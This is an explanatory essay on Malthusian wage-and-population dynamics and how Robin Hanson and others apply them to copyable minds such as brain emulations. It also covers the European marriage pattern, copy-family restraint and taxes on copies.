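# Pre-industrial Malthusian population dynamics as a model for minds that can be copied

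## The Malthusian model and what a copyable mind is

In the Malthusian model, higher wages make the population grow, and a larger population pushes wages back down. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, set out the argument in 1798 in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. Economic historians mostly use it to explain why farm labourers' wages showed so little lasting improvement before about 1800. The economist Robin Hanson, and others after him, have applied it to a different kind of worker, a mind that runs on a computer and could be copied like software. If making a new worker becomes almost free, do workers end up as poor as most farm labourers were before 1800?

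### Wages, births and deaths

Malthus argued that in a farming country, population growth lowers wages and higher wages make the population grow. A gain in wages therefore leads to population growth that pushes wages back down.

Wages fall as population grows because the amount of land stays the same. The economic historian Gregory Clark gives the example of a fifty-acre farm in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter on life before 1800. A farmer working alone does best by leaving cattle or sheep to fend for themselves. With a second worker he can also keep milk cows. With more he can plough for grain, and with more still he can run the land as a garden, weeding by hand and saving every scrap of manure. Each step raises output by less than the one before. Around 1800, one acre in coastal China or Japan could support a family, while England had nearly twenty acres for each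 farm worker. Economists call an input that nobody can increase, like land, a fixed factor, and they call the output that one more worker adds the marginal product. In a competitive labour market the wage settles at about the marginal product, so it falls as workers are added.

Wages affect population through what Malthus called checks. Preventive checks, such as late marriage or contraception, lower births when times are hard, and positive checks, such as hunger or disease, raise deaths ("positive" does not mean good here). Some such restraint must have operated for a very long time. Women can bear twelve or more children, yet Clark estimates that an average of only 2.005 children per woman survived to adulthood between 130,000 BC, when there were perhaps 100,000 people, and 1800, when there were 770 million. This shows that births and deaths nearly balanced, but not that wages kept them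 in balance, which is harder to test.

### The model in two equations

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, fitted a model of this sort to English wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Stripped to its core, it consists of a wage equation and a population equation:

w = φ + a − αn

g = ω + γw

The wage equation has these parts:

- w is the logarithm of the real wage, meaning the wage in terms of the goods it buys.
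- n is the logarithm of the population, which stands in for the number of workers.
- a is the logarithm of productivity, the output that a given amount of land and labour yields.
- φ is a constant, which is larger the more land there is.
- α (alpha) is the wage slope, the percentage by which wages fall when the number of workers rises by one per cent.

And the population equation has these:

- g is population growth, the change in n from one period to the next. The periods in the English study are decades, and growth in one decade depends on the wage in the decade before.
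- ω is a constant that collects whatever else affects births and deaths, such as marriage customs, hygiene or the level of violence.
- γ (gamma) is the population response, or how much population growth rises when income rises by a given proportion.

The logarithms are there for convenience. Equal steps in a logarithm are equal proportional changes, so a rule about percentages becomes a straight line.

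The number γ combines the preventive and positive checks. A society where hard times delay marriages could have the same γ as one where hard times raise the death rate, though people would care which one they lived in. Parents who grow richer may also spend the money on raising a few children better, which works against Malthus's prediction, and the more they do this, the smaller γ is.

The wage equation comes from a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. If output is A × Z^α × L^(1−α), with A for productivity, Z for land and L for labour, then the marginal product of labour, which sets the wage, is (1−α) × A × (Z/L)^α. Taking logarithms gives the first equation. Suppose α = 0.5 and the population grows fourfold on the same land. The wage changes by a factor of 4^(−0.5), so it halves. Total output doubles, as do total wages and total rent. In this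 model, wages can therefore fall while a country's total income rises.

The fixed factor can be something other than land. Whelan (2021), in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes*, uses the same formula with a fixed stock of capital in place of land and gets the same falling wage. The result does require some factor to be fixed. If α is zero, the population can grow without limit and the wage never changes. Clark also treats the trade-off between population and income as the assumption that the result depends on.

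This simplified model assumes that employers compete for workers. Bouscasse and colleagues call this a strong assumption for medieval England, but point out that if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, only the constant φ would change. Their full version adds shocks such as plagues, the number of days people worked, and capital. When owners can add ploughs and barns as the workforce grows, the wage slope is α/(1−β), where α is the weight of land in production and β is the weight of capital. Without capital, the wage slope is α.

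### Why the wage settles, and where

Setting population growth to zero in the second equation gives w = −ω/γ. This is the subsistence wage, at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. Neither a nor α appears in it, so the state of technology and the amount of land do not affect it. It depends only on how births and deaths respond to income.

The word "subsistence" misleads people, because a subsistence wage in this sense need not be a starvation wage and can be well above one where customs hold births down. *The Malthusian Trap*, an introductory essay on how economic historians use the model, makes the same point about "Malthusian", which refers to a relationship between population and income, not to a particular standard of living.

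A diagram in Clark's chapter shows why an economy ends up at the subsistence wage wherever it starts. It has two graphs, one above the other, with the same horizontal axis, which measures income (the wage can stand in for it). In the upper graph, the birth rate rises with income and the death rate falls, and the two lines cross at the subsistence wage. In the lower graph, the vertical axis measures population, and the single curve slopes downward because wages are lower when the population is larger.

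When the population is small, the lower curve gives a high wage, to the right of the crossing point. The upper graph shows that births exceed deaths at that wage, so the population grows and the economy moves up and to the left along the lower curve, towards lower wages. Growth stops when the wage reaches the crossing point, the only wage at which births equal deaths. When the population is too large, the wage is below subsistence and deaths exceed births, so the population shrinks and the survivors' wages rise.

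The equations give the pace as well as the direction. In each period the distance between the population and its resting point shrinks by a fraction α × γ, both numbers counting for the same amount. A population that responds weakly to wages gets there slowly. (The argument needs α × γ to be below 2. Beyond that, the population would overshoot by more each time and never settle.)

Some odd conclusions follow from the upper graph. If people start marrying younger, there are more births at every level of income, so the crossing point moves left and the country ends up with more people on a lower wage. Better sanitation has the same effect because it lowers deaths at every level of income. In this model, war and disease raise the wages of survivors. Clark accepts all of this as part of the logic of the world before 1800, but adds that fewer deaths at least mean longer lives.

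### What an invention does

Suppose someone improves the plough. Slides that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) prepared on their research on England trace the effects through three points on a graph of wages against population. At A, the wage is at subsistence. The invention immediately raises the wage to B, because the population has not had time to change. Since the wage is now above subsistence, the population grows, and the economy moves down the new, higher curve to C, where the wage is the same as at A but the population is larger.

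In the earlier example, with α = 0.5, an invention that doubles productivity doubles the wage. The population then grows until it is four times as large, which brings the wage back to its old level. Clark writes that sporadic technological advance before 1800 "produced people, not wealth". Malthus thought China was the clearest case, because its farmers got a great deal out of every acre and yet, by his account, the poor lived on almost nothing. He expected progress in Europe to have the same result. CORE Econ, a free online economics textbook, says he believed the great majority would in the long run earn only enough to stay alive. That is gloomier than the two equations support, since they imply only that the wage returns to the level at which the population stops growing, which may be more than people need to stay alive.

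The people who live during the move from B to C do gain, though. Their total gain depends on how long the move takes, and if it takes two centuries, several generations are better off for their whole lives.

The conclusion also depends on inventions arriving one at a time, which is how Malthus and his contemporary David Ricardo saw them. If productivity keeps growing, the result changes. Let μ (mu) stand for productivity growth, the rate at which output from the same inputs increases. For the wage to hold steady, the population must grow just fast enough to cancel the improvement, which means at a rate of μ/α. But a population only grows at that rate if the wage is above subsistence. Putting μ/α in place of g in the population equation gives the steady wage:

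w = μ/(αγ) − ω/γ

The last term is again the subsistence wage. The first term is a permanent premium on top of it, which Bouscasse and colleagues also derive from their full model. Workers can therefore live above subsistence permanently even in a thoroughly Malthusian economy, as long as inventions keep coming and people are slow to multiply.

The size of the premium is very sensitive to γ. If α is 0.5, productivity grows by 3 per cent a decade and γ is 0.1, which is near the higher estimates for England before 1800, the steady wage is about 80 per cent above subsistence. If γ were ten times as large and nothing else changed, the premium would be about 6 per cent. The premium stays above zero as long as productivity grows, but it is very small when population growth responds strongly to wages.

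### Copyable minds

A copyable mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and that someone can duplicate with its memories and skills. Such a mind might come about in two ways.

One way to make a copyable mind is emulation, which Hanson (1994) describes in *If Uploads Come First*. Researchers first learn to model the small parts of a brain, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each part changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They then take a particular brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models of the parts are good enough, the computer responds to inputs as that brain would have. Hanson compares this to porting software, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it is written in. The resulting emulation, also called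 an upload or "em", is a copyable mind with the original person's memories, skills and temperament. Hanson grants that some people will doubt whether an emulation feels anything, but his economic argument requires only that it act and work as the original person would.

The other way is to program or train a mind that is not a model of any one person's brain. These artificial systems can also be copied, since whoever holds the saved state can load it onto a second machine, but they may differ from uploads in who gets the money. Hanson's uploads are people with human motives, who decide whether to make copies and who earn, borrow and repay. He thought that having loyal artificial intelligences of human ability would be more like owning slaves. When somebody owns the artificial system doing the work, "the wage" has to mean the price of that work, whoever receives it. Hanson wrote that many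 of the consequences he had described might no longer apply once human-level artificial intelligence became available at competitive cost.

Three more terms apply to both kinds. A template is the saved state of a trained mind, from which someone makes copies. A copy family, or clan, is all the copies descended from one template. The running cost is the total cost of the rented hardware, power and upkeep that keep one copy going. Hanson's uploads could run at many times human speed if someone paid for faster hardware, so an hourly wage means little for them. He measures wages per unit of work produced, and running costs must be measured the same way before the two can be compared.

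Hanson argues that copying would drive wages down towards that cost. To judge this claim, it helps to know how a copyable mind differs from the farm family Malthus considered.

The most obvious difference is the time it takes to make a worker. A farming couple who married early because the harvests were good added no workers for a decade or more, and then only a few. Copying a mind means reading out its state and writing it into another machine. Hanson thinks the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make the hardware and someone could pay for it. This difference appears in the population equation as γ, which was a few per cent a decade in farming England.

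Uploads also avoid the expense of childhood. Parents had to feed a child for years before it could support itself, which was a large part of the reason poor couples waited to marry. An upload can start work as soon as it is copied. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer considers making a copy of herself. She could launch the copy in debt for its own brain and body, provided that its expected wages would cover the repayments and leave it a life it would think worth living. Lenders, rather than parents, would bear the expense until the copy repaid them.

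Skills pass on differently too. A ploughman's son had to learn to plough, but the lawyer's copy already knows contract law and shares her tastes, habits and willingness to work for a given wage. The two equations leave this out and treat labour as identical units. That is a tolerable way to describe field work but a doubtful one for a population in which copies of a single exceptional worker might make up a large share.

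Copies also differ from pre-industrial workers in what they need to live. Before 1800 most spending went on food, clothing and shelter, nearly all of which came from the land, so the fixed factor that held wages down also supplied what workers needed to survive. A copy needs hardware and electricity. Factories can make more hardware, and it is not obvious what, if anything, would be the fixed factor in place of land. The subsistence wage of a farm population also had to cover raising the next generation, because a population whose members could only just feed themselves would die out. A copy's subsistence wage would not have to cover this, since the number of copies can hold steady without any of them raising children.

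The last difference is how a worker ends. When a farm worker died, what he knew was lost unless he had taught it to someone. A copy whose earnings no longer cover its running cost is, in Hanson's word, "evicted" from its hardware. Eviction is the closest equivalent among copies to a positive check, and it can happen as quickly as copying. But the template may still be on file, in which case the only loss is what the copy experienced since someone last saved its state. Hanson expects some minds to regard this as death and refuse any venture that risks it, and others to think it no worse than forgetting a party where they drank too much.

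## The argument that copying would push wages down to the cost of running a mind

Hanson expects uploads to disagree about whether a poor or short life is worth starting, but he expects this to have little effect on wages, because the uploads most willing to make copies would set the pay for everyone else in their trade.

### A lawyer who can copy herself

Hanson starts with an upload, a contract lawyer, who does not care whether more people like her exist. This keeps the economics separate from people's feelings about copies. Someone else offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep everything that only one person can have, such as a painting, a spouse or her present job, and the copy would start without them.

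She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life "worth living", meaning better than never having existed. Since the copy can practise contract law from its first day, this depends on whether its wages, plus interest on whatever she gives it to start with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If she expects wages well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt. Hanson notes that the original lawyer could be the lender, and that the deal might look more like a joint investment than an ordinary loan.

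He then adds her feelings about copies back in. She may like their company but dislike competing with them for work. Either way, there is a lowest expected income at which she will still make a copy. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that, she and her copies, who share her values and face the same choice, will keep making more. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, so copying stops when pay falls to that level.

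Hanson grants that some uploads, "perhaps even most", would not accept this reasoning. But suppose 999 lawyers in a thousand refuse ever to make a copy, and the last one will copy herself for a tenth of the going wage. The others' refusals don't limit how many copies she makes, and clients will hire whoever reads a contract equally well for less, so pay falls to that tenth. By then many of the lawyers who refused have lost their work, the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of them are copies of her. In a pre-industrial county, by contrast, one farming couple who wanted children whatever the wage could never have changed what labourers earned.

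The argument requires a few uploads willing to copy themselves, because a single copy family with no rivals would earn more by limiting its numbers. Hanson says in a footnote that he means enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. He also expects some families to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they can charge enough to recover a large initial training cost, much as software companies do.

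The same reasoning applies to trades that no upload has yet learned. If pay in a trade exceeds an upload's minimum even after the cost of learning it, and someone will lend the money, she can make copies who intend to learn it. Hanson lists several things that would slow this down. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so he thinks janitors would be safe from this competition for longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time however fast the newcomer thinks. A large family of copies would also think alike, which is a handicap in creative work, though in contract law a large, uniform workforce might benefit from a shared reputation. Most of these obstacles would only cause delays, but the handicap in creative work could be permanent, which would leave other workers with an advantage there.

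### Why total wealth rises while each copy gets poorer

In Hanson's population explosion, the number of uploads grows faster than their total wealth. There is more wealth, but more uploads share it.

He gives no figures, but we can calculate some from the wage equation. Suppose the wage slope α for legal work is 0.5, and the lawyer most willing to copy herself will keep doing so until the wage falls to a tenth of today's. The wage falls that far when there are a hundred times as many lawyers, since 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. Together they earn ten times what lawyers earned before. If she would accept a hundredth of today's wage, there would be ten thousand times as many lawyers, earning a hundred times as much in total. The lower the wage she accepts, the less each copy earns and the more lawyers earn in total.

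Those totals are before expenses. Each copy has to pay for its own machine, so as the wage approaches the running cost, the copy has almost nothing left over. But a copy that produces more than it costs to run still adds to the economy, and lenders who want their money back would fund only such copies. Most of the gain goes to lenders and to owners of whatever is scarce.

So the people who gain are mostly those who own assets. Hanson counts as wealth the market value of all capital, including land, company shares and people's ability to earn. Ordinary people's ability to earn would lose much of its value. But he argues that most of them would still end up richer, and could stop working, if they held a range of other assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and if a large part of upload wages went to repay loans.

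Hanson says this would require lenders to have legal ways to hold copies to their debts, such as refusing loans to any upload whose copy family included a deliberate defaulter, or lending to the family as a whole. It would also require people to spread their assets before wages fell. He expects some to fail to do so and then demand help, in which case he would rather governments taxed copies than banned them.

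He does not think the copied uploads would lose by their own standards either, because they chose to have many poorer copies instead of one richer self, as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. The comparison is partly fair. In both cases one person makes the choice and another lives with it, but a copy starts with the same values that led to the choice, and a child may not.

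### Where the copying would stop

Hanson sees two limits that could end the explosion. One is a limit of values, reached when almost no capable upload finds another copy worth making at the prevailing wage. By "values" he means all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions. The other is a limit of subsistence, reached when a lower standard of living would reduce what copies produce, and so what they earn, by so much that they could not afford even that standard.

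How far the wage falls depends on which limit it reaches first. If every upload insisted on long holidays and a comfortable home for each copy, growth would stop while the wage was still far above the running cost, just as population growth could stop above subsistence in a farming society where people married late. If uploads would accept any wage that kept them running, the wage would fall to roughly the running cost.

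Hanson thinks people's current values would keep wages above subsistence, because few of those who would make productive uploads would be willing to work for subsistence wages. He expects this limit to fail because copying changes which values are common.

### Why selection would remove the limit of values

Hanson begins with ordinary families. He argues that if children inherit their parents' values, parents who want large families leave more descendants who want the same. Given enough generations, a species should end up with values that favour the largest population its technology can sustain, and the fastest sustainable growth as the technology improves. Wealth per person has risen for a few centuries, but he does not take this as proof that people want too few children to bring back poverty, because a few centuries is only about a dozen generations.

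For this claim Hanson cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, a 1990 paper by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. On this view, people like comfort, leisure and friendship because those tastes helped their ancestors to multiply. In 1994 Hanson thought Europe's declining populations were a temporary result of conditions changing faster than values could.

His example of a minority that could come to dominate is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who, he notes, had averaged nine children per family for a century. In Bostrom (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also discusses the Hutterites, adding that they oppose birth control and have kept growing even though many members leave. Bostrom thinks Malthus would eventually be proved right if social and economic conditions stayed as they are.

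A group whose couples each have nine children grows four and a half times larger in each generation. If all the children survived, stayed in the group and had families of the same size, and the rest of the population held steady, a group that began as one person in ten thousand would be a majority within seven generations.

Real Hutterites do leave, however, and people everywhere pick up ideas from outside the family. Hanson replies that families can also pass on how open they are to outside ideas, so lineages that resist ideas about having fewer children should spread over a long enough time. That is plausible, but a group that has kept its birth rate high for a century is weak evidence for it.

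Hanson thinks the process is too slow in humans to keep up with a changing economy, but that copying would make it fast. A child takes after two parents and is then shaped by many other people, but if an upload is content to work for very little, all her copies start out content with it too. As wages fall, only uploads willing to accept the lower pay keep copying themselves. He concludes that most uploads would soon share the values of the few early ones who had accepted the least pay. After that, values could change only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to harsh circumstances.

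Lenders would speed this up by looking from the start for capable uploads with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson considers that someone might also alter minds with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. He does not advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who treat copies, training and leisure alike as investments, rather than to make uploads as poor as possible. Uploads who were shy of copying would end up with a shrinking share of both wealth and population. Uploads who copied wildly because they liked having many copies would be numerous for a while, but would then lose out too because they had spent money on copies that did not pay for themselves. Suppose one lineage earns 5 per cent a year on its wealth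 and another, which makes copies for their own sake, earns 3 per cent. After a century the first lineage's wealth has grown about 130-fold and the second's about 19-fold, and the first can afford far more copies. Selection would preserve rest that keeps a worker productive but eliminate "frills". Hanson also expects most uploads to give up having children, because a child costs much more than a copy and would rarely repay the expense.

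Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks selection would go further than this. On the economics site Econlib (2016), he asked why the uploads would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If they were, he argues, Hanson could not predict how they would live from how typical humans behave. This is a serious objection to Hanson's detailed picture of upload society, but it makes values look like an even weaker limit.

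Little selection would be needed if large fractions of people were willing to create copies who will earn little. That is the only willingness required, according to a commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Another commenter imagines an egoist who does not identify with her copies and would agree to copying with almost no assurance about what happened to them. Hanson's lawyer, by contrast, asks whether her copy would be glad to exist.

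### From one trade to the whole economy

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extends the argument from contract law to an economy in which emulations, or ems, do most of the work. He also gives numbers in place of "a few" willing uploads. By the time researchers have scanned 1,000 humans to make ems that compete for jobs, and have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. This is a wide margin, since a copy at the upper end would spend only about a quarter of its pay on those costs.

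A passage by Hanson that Caplan quotes on Econlib repeats the two assumptions from 1994. Whenever a job opens up, some capable em must be ready to make a copy to take it, and ems must not band together to keep wages high. Hanson also says that wages would still compensate for the cost of training, but the premium for being smarter, healthier or better looking would mostly disappear. A gifted lawyer earns more today partly because people like her are scarce, but employers could have as many copies of her as they wanted. Employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

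Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, even though each wage is low. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes labour's share falling to almost nothing, with nearly all income going to capital. They differ mostly in how they classify the same payments. Hanson counts ems' earnings as wages, while Bostrom counts working minds as capital, so their earnings are income for whoever owns them.

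### Owners, investors and clans

Whether a working mind is free or owned makes little difference to what it receives, according to Bostrom's chapter 11, which deals with worlds where no single power is in control. A free worker on a subsistence wage spends all of it on necessities, and an owner pays for a slave's necessities directly, so neither worker has anything left over. Bostrom thinks that if a law pushed wages above subsistence, investors would copy workers who were willing to accept less or to hand the surplus back to the investors.

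A commenter under *Superintelligence 18*, whom another participant calls Robin, objects that being poor is not like being a slave, since most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. Robin Hanson has also argued that low wages protect ems from enslavement, because owning a worker whose output barely covers its upkeep brings little profit. In his Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he warned that regulations keeping em wages above the cost of upkeep would increase the temptation to enslave them.

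Bostrom also explains why investors would invest heavily in a single digital worker. A new human worker needs fifteen to thirty years of food, housing and education before entering the economy. An investor could train one digital mind for years and then copy it millions of times, so even a small improvement would be worth a great deal. An employer could also make copies when demand rose and end them when it fell, or replace a tired worker each evening with a saved version that had just rested.

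Low wages need not make everyone poor, because some would have property. Bostrom imagines clans that start with different amounts of property and choose their own policies:

- Some spend what they have, and their members end up living on wages or dying.
- Others invest but reproduce without limit, until their own members are so poor that deaths nearly match births and the clan can grow only as fast as its resources.
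- Others keep their numbers growing more slowly than their capital, and their members get richer.

Redistribution would undo the careful clans' advantage. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's guide to the first part of the chapter, says that a population whose new members draw on a common pool will probably grow until resources run short, whereas one in which parents pay for their own children can avoid this. The careful clans protect their income from property, but wages in the outside market would be just as low.

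### Why the model failed for humans

Bostrom regards scarcity as the normal condition of life. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in 9,000 years, and he argues that for most of that time it was about as large as the economy could support. Most people earned just enough to survive and raise two children to adulthood. Output began to outpace population growth only after the Industrial Revolution, and he considers the time since a brief aberration.

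Caplan draws a harsher lesson about the Malthusian model from the same period. He wrote on Econlib that for biological humans it has been "a colossal failure for centuries", but that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. This concession is significant because he criticized the book in the same post, calling some of its claims insane and complaining that Hanson neglects the welfare of biological humans.

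In another Econlib post, Caplan described a conversation in which he and Hanson almost completely agreed. Intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist, while humans would still consume well above subsistence. Human wages would also fall, because the machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for human workers. Humans would therefore have to pay for their consumption with something other than wages.

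Hanson explains the failure in *AI is Acceleration*, an early 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He writes that over the last thousand years people have greatly increased how fast wealth can grow, but have not much increased how fast the human population can. Wealth per person therefore rose. He expects this to end, "with a return to subsistence wages", once there are better ways to grow a population.

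This fits the premium that steady productivity growth adds to the subsistence wage. Copying would shrink that premium by making the population response γ very large. But slow reproduction does not explain why couples in many rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves, although they could afford more. Hanson's argument therefore also depends on his claim that selection would change what minds want.

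### Hanson's position in 2026

Hanson extends the argument in *AI is Acceleration*, where he treats artificial systems and ems together. In 1994 he thought many of his conclusions might no longer hold once human-level artificial intelligence became affordable, and in 2016 he assumed that artificial systems would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He now writes that when artificial systems can replace most human labour, human wages should fall to the systems' subsistence level, which is well below that of humans. He advises people to insure against suddenly losing their jobs.

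In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader objects that economics has a poor record of predicting decades or centuries ahead. Another asks what incentives would lead "us" to grow the population until wages fell back to subsistence. Hanson's answer to the second reader is the contract lawyer example, in which nobody wants the overall result but each copy is still worth making to the person who makes it. The first reader's doubt is harder to dismiss. Replies that appear to be Hanson's say that he is only using standard economics to predict what will happen and makes no claim about when artificial systems will reach human level.

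On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson said that falling human fertility had upset the assumption of continued growth behind *The Age of Em*. He now thinks that several centuries of decline, with innovation close to a halt, could come before something revives fertility. That would delay copyable minds without changing what they would earn.

### What the argument takes for granted

The wage falls to the running cost only if copying is cheap and people are free to do it. If copies were expensive to make, lenders would finance one only when its pay would cover both its upkeep and the loan repayments, so the wage would stay above the running cost by the size of the repayments. A tax on copies would have a similar effect, and an enforced ban would stop copying from pushing wages down at all.

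The argument also requires copiers to compete, because one family that controlled a trade, or a few families that kept to an agreement, could keep wages up by making fewer copies. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying across the whole economy, but he thinks this would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

The copies must also be able to do the work. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, thinks smart machines will always complement human workers, though which workers they complement will change. His example is a doctor whose real job is to be a therapist, friend and persuader. If patients insist on a human for that, her wage need not fall. Their preference would protect some human wages but not those of copies, who would still compete with each other for all the work that clients let them do.

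Finally, copies need hardware, and someone has to pay for it. If factories can build machines cheaply and without limit, the running cost is low, but wages fall to that cost only if something else stays scarce, as land did for farmers. Matthew Barnett makes this point without emulations in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a January 2025 article from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence. He argues that if investment cannot quickly expand essential inputs, each extra worker would add less.

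If hardware is scarce, the wage and the running cost can meet at a much higher level. Suppose a copy earns ten times what it costs to run and nobody can build more machines. People who want to run copies would bid up the rent on existing machines until it took up the difference. The owners of the machines would collect this scarcity rent, and the copies would keep no more than before.

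## The argument that copying could be restrained

Hanson's argument that wages would fall to the cost of running an upload holds only if some uploads stay free to copy themselves as long as copying is profitable. Farming families in north-west Europe limited their numbers for centuries by marrying late or not at all. Perhaps copyable minds could similarly limit their copying, or somebody could force them to.

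### Late marriage in north-west Europe

In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal claimed in an essay that most of Europe had, for at least two centuries, followed a marriage pattern that was "unique or almost unique in the world". West of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, women married late and many never married. Three-quarters of western European women were unmarried at 25, according to an encyclopedia article, *The European Marriage Pattern*. Hajnal compared them with women in Asia and Africa, mostly in the early twentieth century. Only about a quarter of those women were still single in their early twenties, and 2 or 3 per cent in their late forties, according to *European Marriage Patterns and their Implications* (2023), a chapter about his essay.

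Historians usually say a society followed the European marriage pattern if women first married at an average age above 23 or 24, more than about 10 to 15 per cent of women never married, and at least 80 per cent of households were nuclear families. In England in the early seventeenth century, the average age at first marriage was over 25 for women and over 27 for men. People married late partly because a new couple had to set up its own home. In farming districts, this required land and animals, and many young people spent years as live-in servants saving for them.

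In 1981 the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield published a reconstruction of England's population from 1541, based on the registers of 404 parishes. Marriage rates rose and fell with real wages, which Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2023), in *Forgotten family*, regard as convincing evidence of the preventive check. The evidence for a year-to-year response was more disputed. Sharp and Weisdorf (2007), in *From Preventive to Permissive Checks*, describe the link between high wheat prices and fewer marriages as well documented. But several economists who analysed the national totals found only a weak response, and one was struck that marriages in France had responded to hard times at least as much as those in England.

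Kelly and Ó Gráda (2011), in *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-industrial England*, analysed individual parishes and found a much stronger response to wages. When farm wages rose by 10 per cent, marriages rose by about 4 or 5 per cent in the same year. The effect peaked within two years, at 4 to 8 per cent depending on the half-century, and then faded. Births rose by 2 to 5 per cent at the peak, with the weakest response after 1750. Responses varied considerably between parishes, and a parish with a strong response in one half-century often had a weak one in the next.

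Kelly and Ó Gráda studied medieval marriage using records of merchets, fines that unfree peasants paid their lord for permission to marry off a daughter. On the Bishop of Winchester's manors between 1269 and 1347, a 10 per cent rise in the price of wheat reduced marriages among poorer families by about 5 per cent over two years. Marriages among richer families rose by about 4 per cent, probably because poor neighbours had to sell land, which gave richer couples somewhere to live. Horrell and colleagues doubt that the preventive check operated this early, and date it to roughly 1600 to 1780. They found no sign that medieval birth rates responded to pay, though they had to construct those birth rates indirectly.

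Their main finding is that higher pay for single women delayed marriage, both for them and for the men they married, whereas higher pay for men led to earlier marriage. Most women on yearly contracts lived in their employer's house and had to stay single to keep the job. They put off marrying when the job paid well and saw marriage as the safer choice when pay was poor, so the restraint came partly from what women would lose by marrying.

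### How late marriage could keep people above bare survival

Later marriage raises the subsistence wage in the Malthusian model, just as earlier marriage lowers it. With fewer births, the population holds steady at a lower death rate, which people have when they eat reasonably well. Suppose later marriage means two fewer births a year for every thousand people, which slows population growth by 2 percentage points a decade. If γ is 0.1, as in the earlier example, the population equation implies that the subsistence wage rises by about 22 per cent.

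In *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, Dennison and Ogilvie conclude that the European marriage pattern, which included late marriage, does not explain Europe's growth. They collected 4,705 observations of marriage and household patterns in 39 European countries, and the most extreme cases of the pattern went with stagnation. England's pattern was moderate. Danish women married more than two years later than English women, yet Denmark was poorer and industrialised later. This is a strong objection to the view that restraint makes a society rich. The Malthusian claim is only that Denmark would have been poorer still if its women had married at 18, and comparing Denmark with England cannot settle that.

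The same custom would do almost nothing for copies. If γ were 10 instead of 0.1, slowing growth by 2 per cent a decade would raise the subsistence wage by only 0.2 per cent. Because the number of copies would respond so strongly to wages, an effective restraint would have to stop copying entirely while the wage was still well above the running cost.

### A copy family that limits its own numbers

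The simplest restraint is for a copy family to decide centrally how many copies to make. Hanson thinks informal understandings might be enough in some families. The members would have good reason to trust each other, since they all started out with the same values.

A family that limits its own numbers bears all of the lost earnings but shares the resulting rise in pay with every other family. Suppose a family supplies one contract lawyer in a hundred and halves its numbers. With a wage slope of 0.5, every lawyer's pay rises by about a quarter of one per cent, and the family loses nearly half its earnings. If the family supplied every lawyer, halving its numbers would raise pay by about 41 per cent, and it would save half its running costs too. Families therefore have a reason to limit themselves only if nobody else can do the same work equally well, so that they can charge for a scarce template.

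A family could also lose control of its template. Hanson warns that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves in hidden places. He suggests that some uploads would want physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks into them. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he also said that some uploads would offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy. If one of these were nearly as good a lawyer as the family's template, the family's restraint would no longer raise anyone's pay.

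### Taxes on copies

A government could instead charge a yearly tax on every copy, so each copy would have to earn enough to cover both the tax and its running cost. If the tax equalled the running cost and the wage slope were 0.5, the wage would settle at twice the running cost and there would be a quarter as many copies as without the tax.

The copies would be no better off, though, since the extra pay would go to the government. Whoever receives the revenue would gain, and so would humans who do the same work, because the copies competing with them would cost more. A one-off tax on making a copy would also raise the wage, but it would favour copies that work for a long time, because their owners or lenders could spread the cost over more years.

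Hanson prefers such a tax to a ban. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than in a world without uploads, leaving more to share with people who had lost their livelihoods. He is less confident that politicians could identify those people. He also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, because he thinks groups are more likely to turn violent when the rest of society isolates them.

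In a footnote, Hanson notes that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately. Most copies would live close to their running cost, while many of the humans receiving the money would own houses or shares. Counting by family could reverse this, since a family of a million copies might be richer in total than any of those humans even if each copy had very little. A flat tax would fall hardest on the copies with the least to spare. Medieval lords avoided some of this problem with the merchet by setting the fine according to the family's wealth and seldom charging the poorest.

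If each copy got back the tax it had paid, it would again need to earn only its running cost, and people would make as many copies as before. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, find the same problem with a basic income for everyone. They agree that fast reproduction could push wages down to what a machine needs to survive, and they assume that copyable minds might have as strong a claim to public support as humans do. If the number of minds grew rapidly, an equal payment to each would soon shrink to less than a human can live on.

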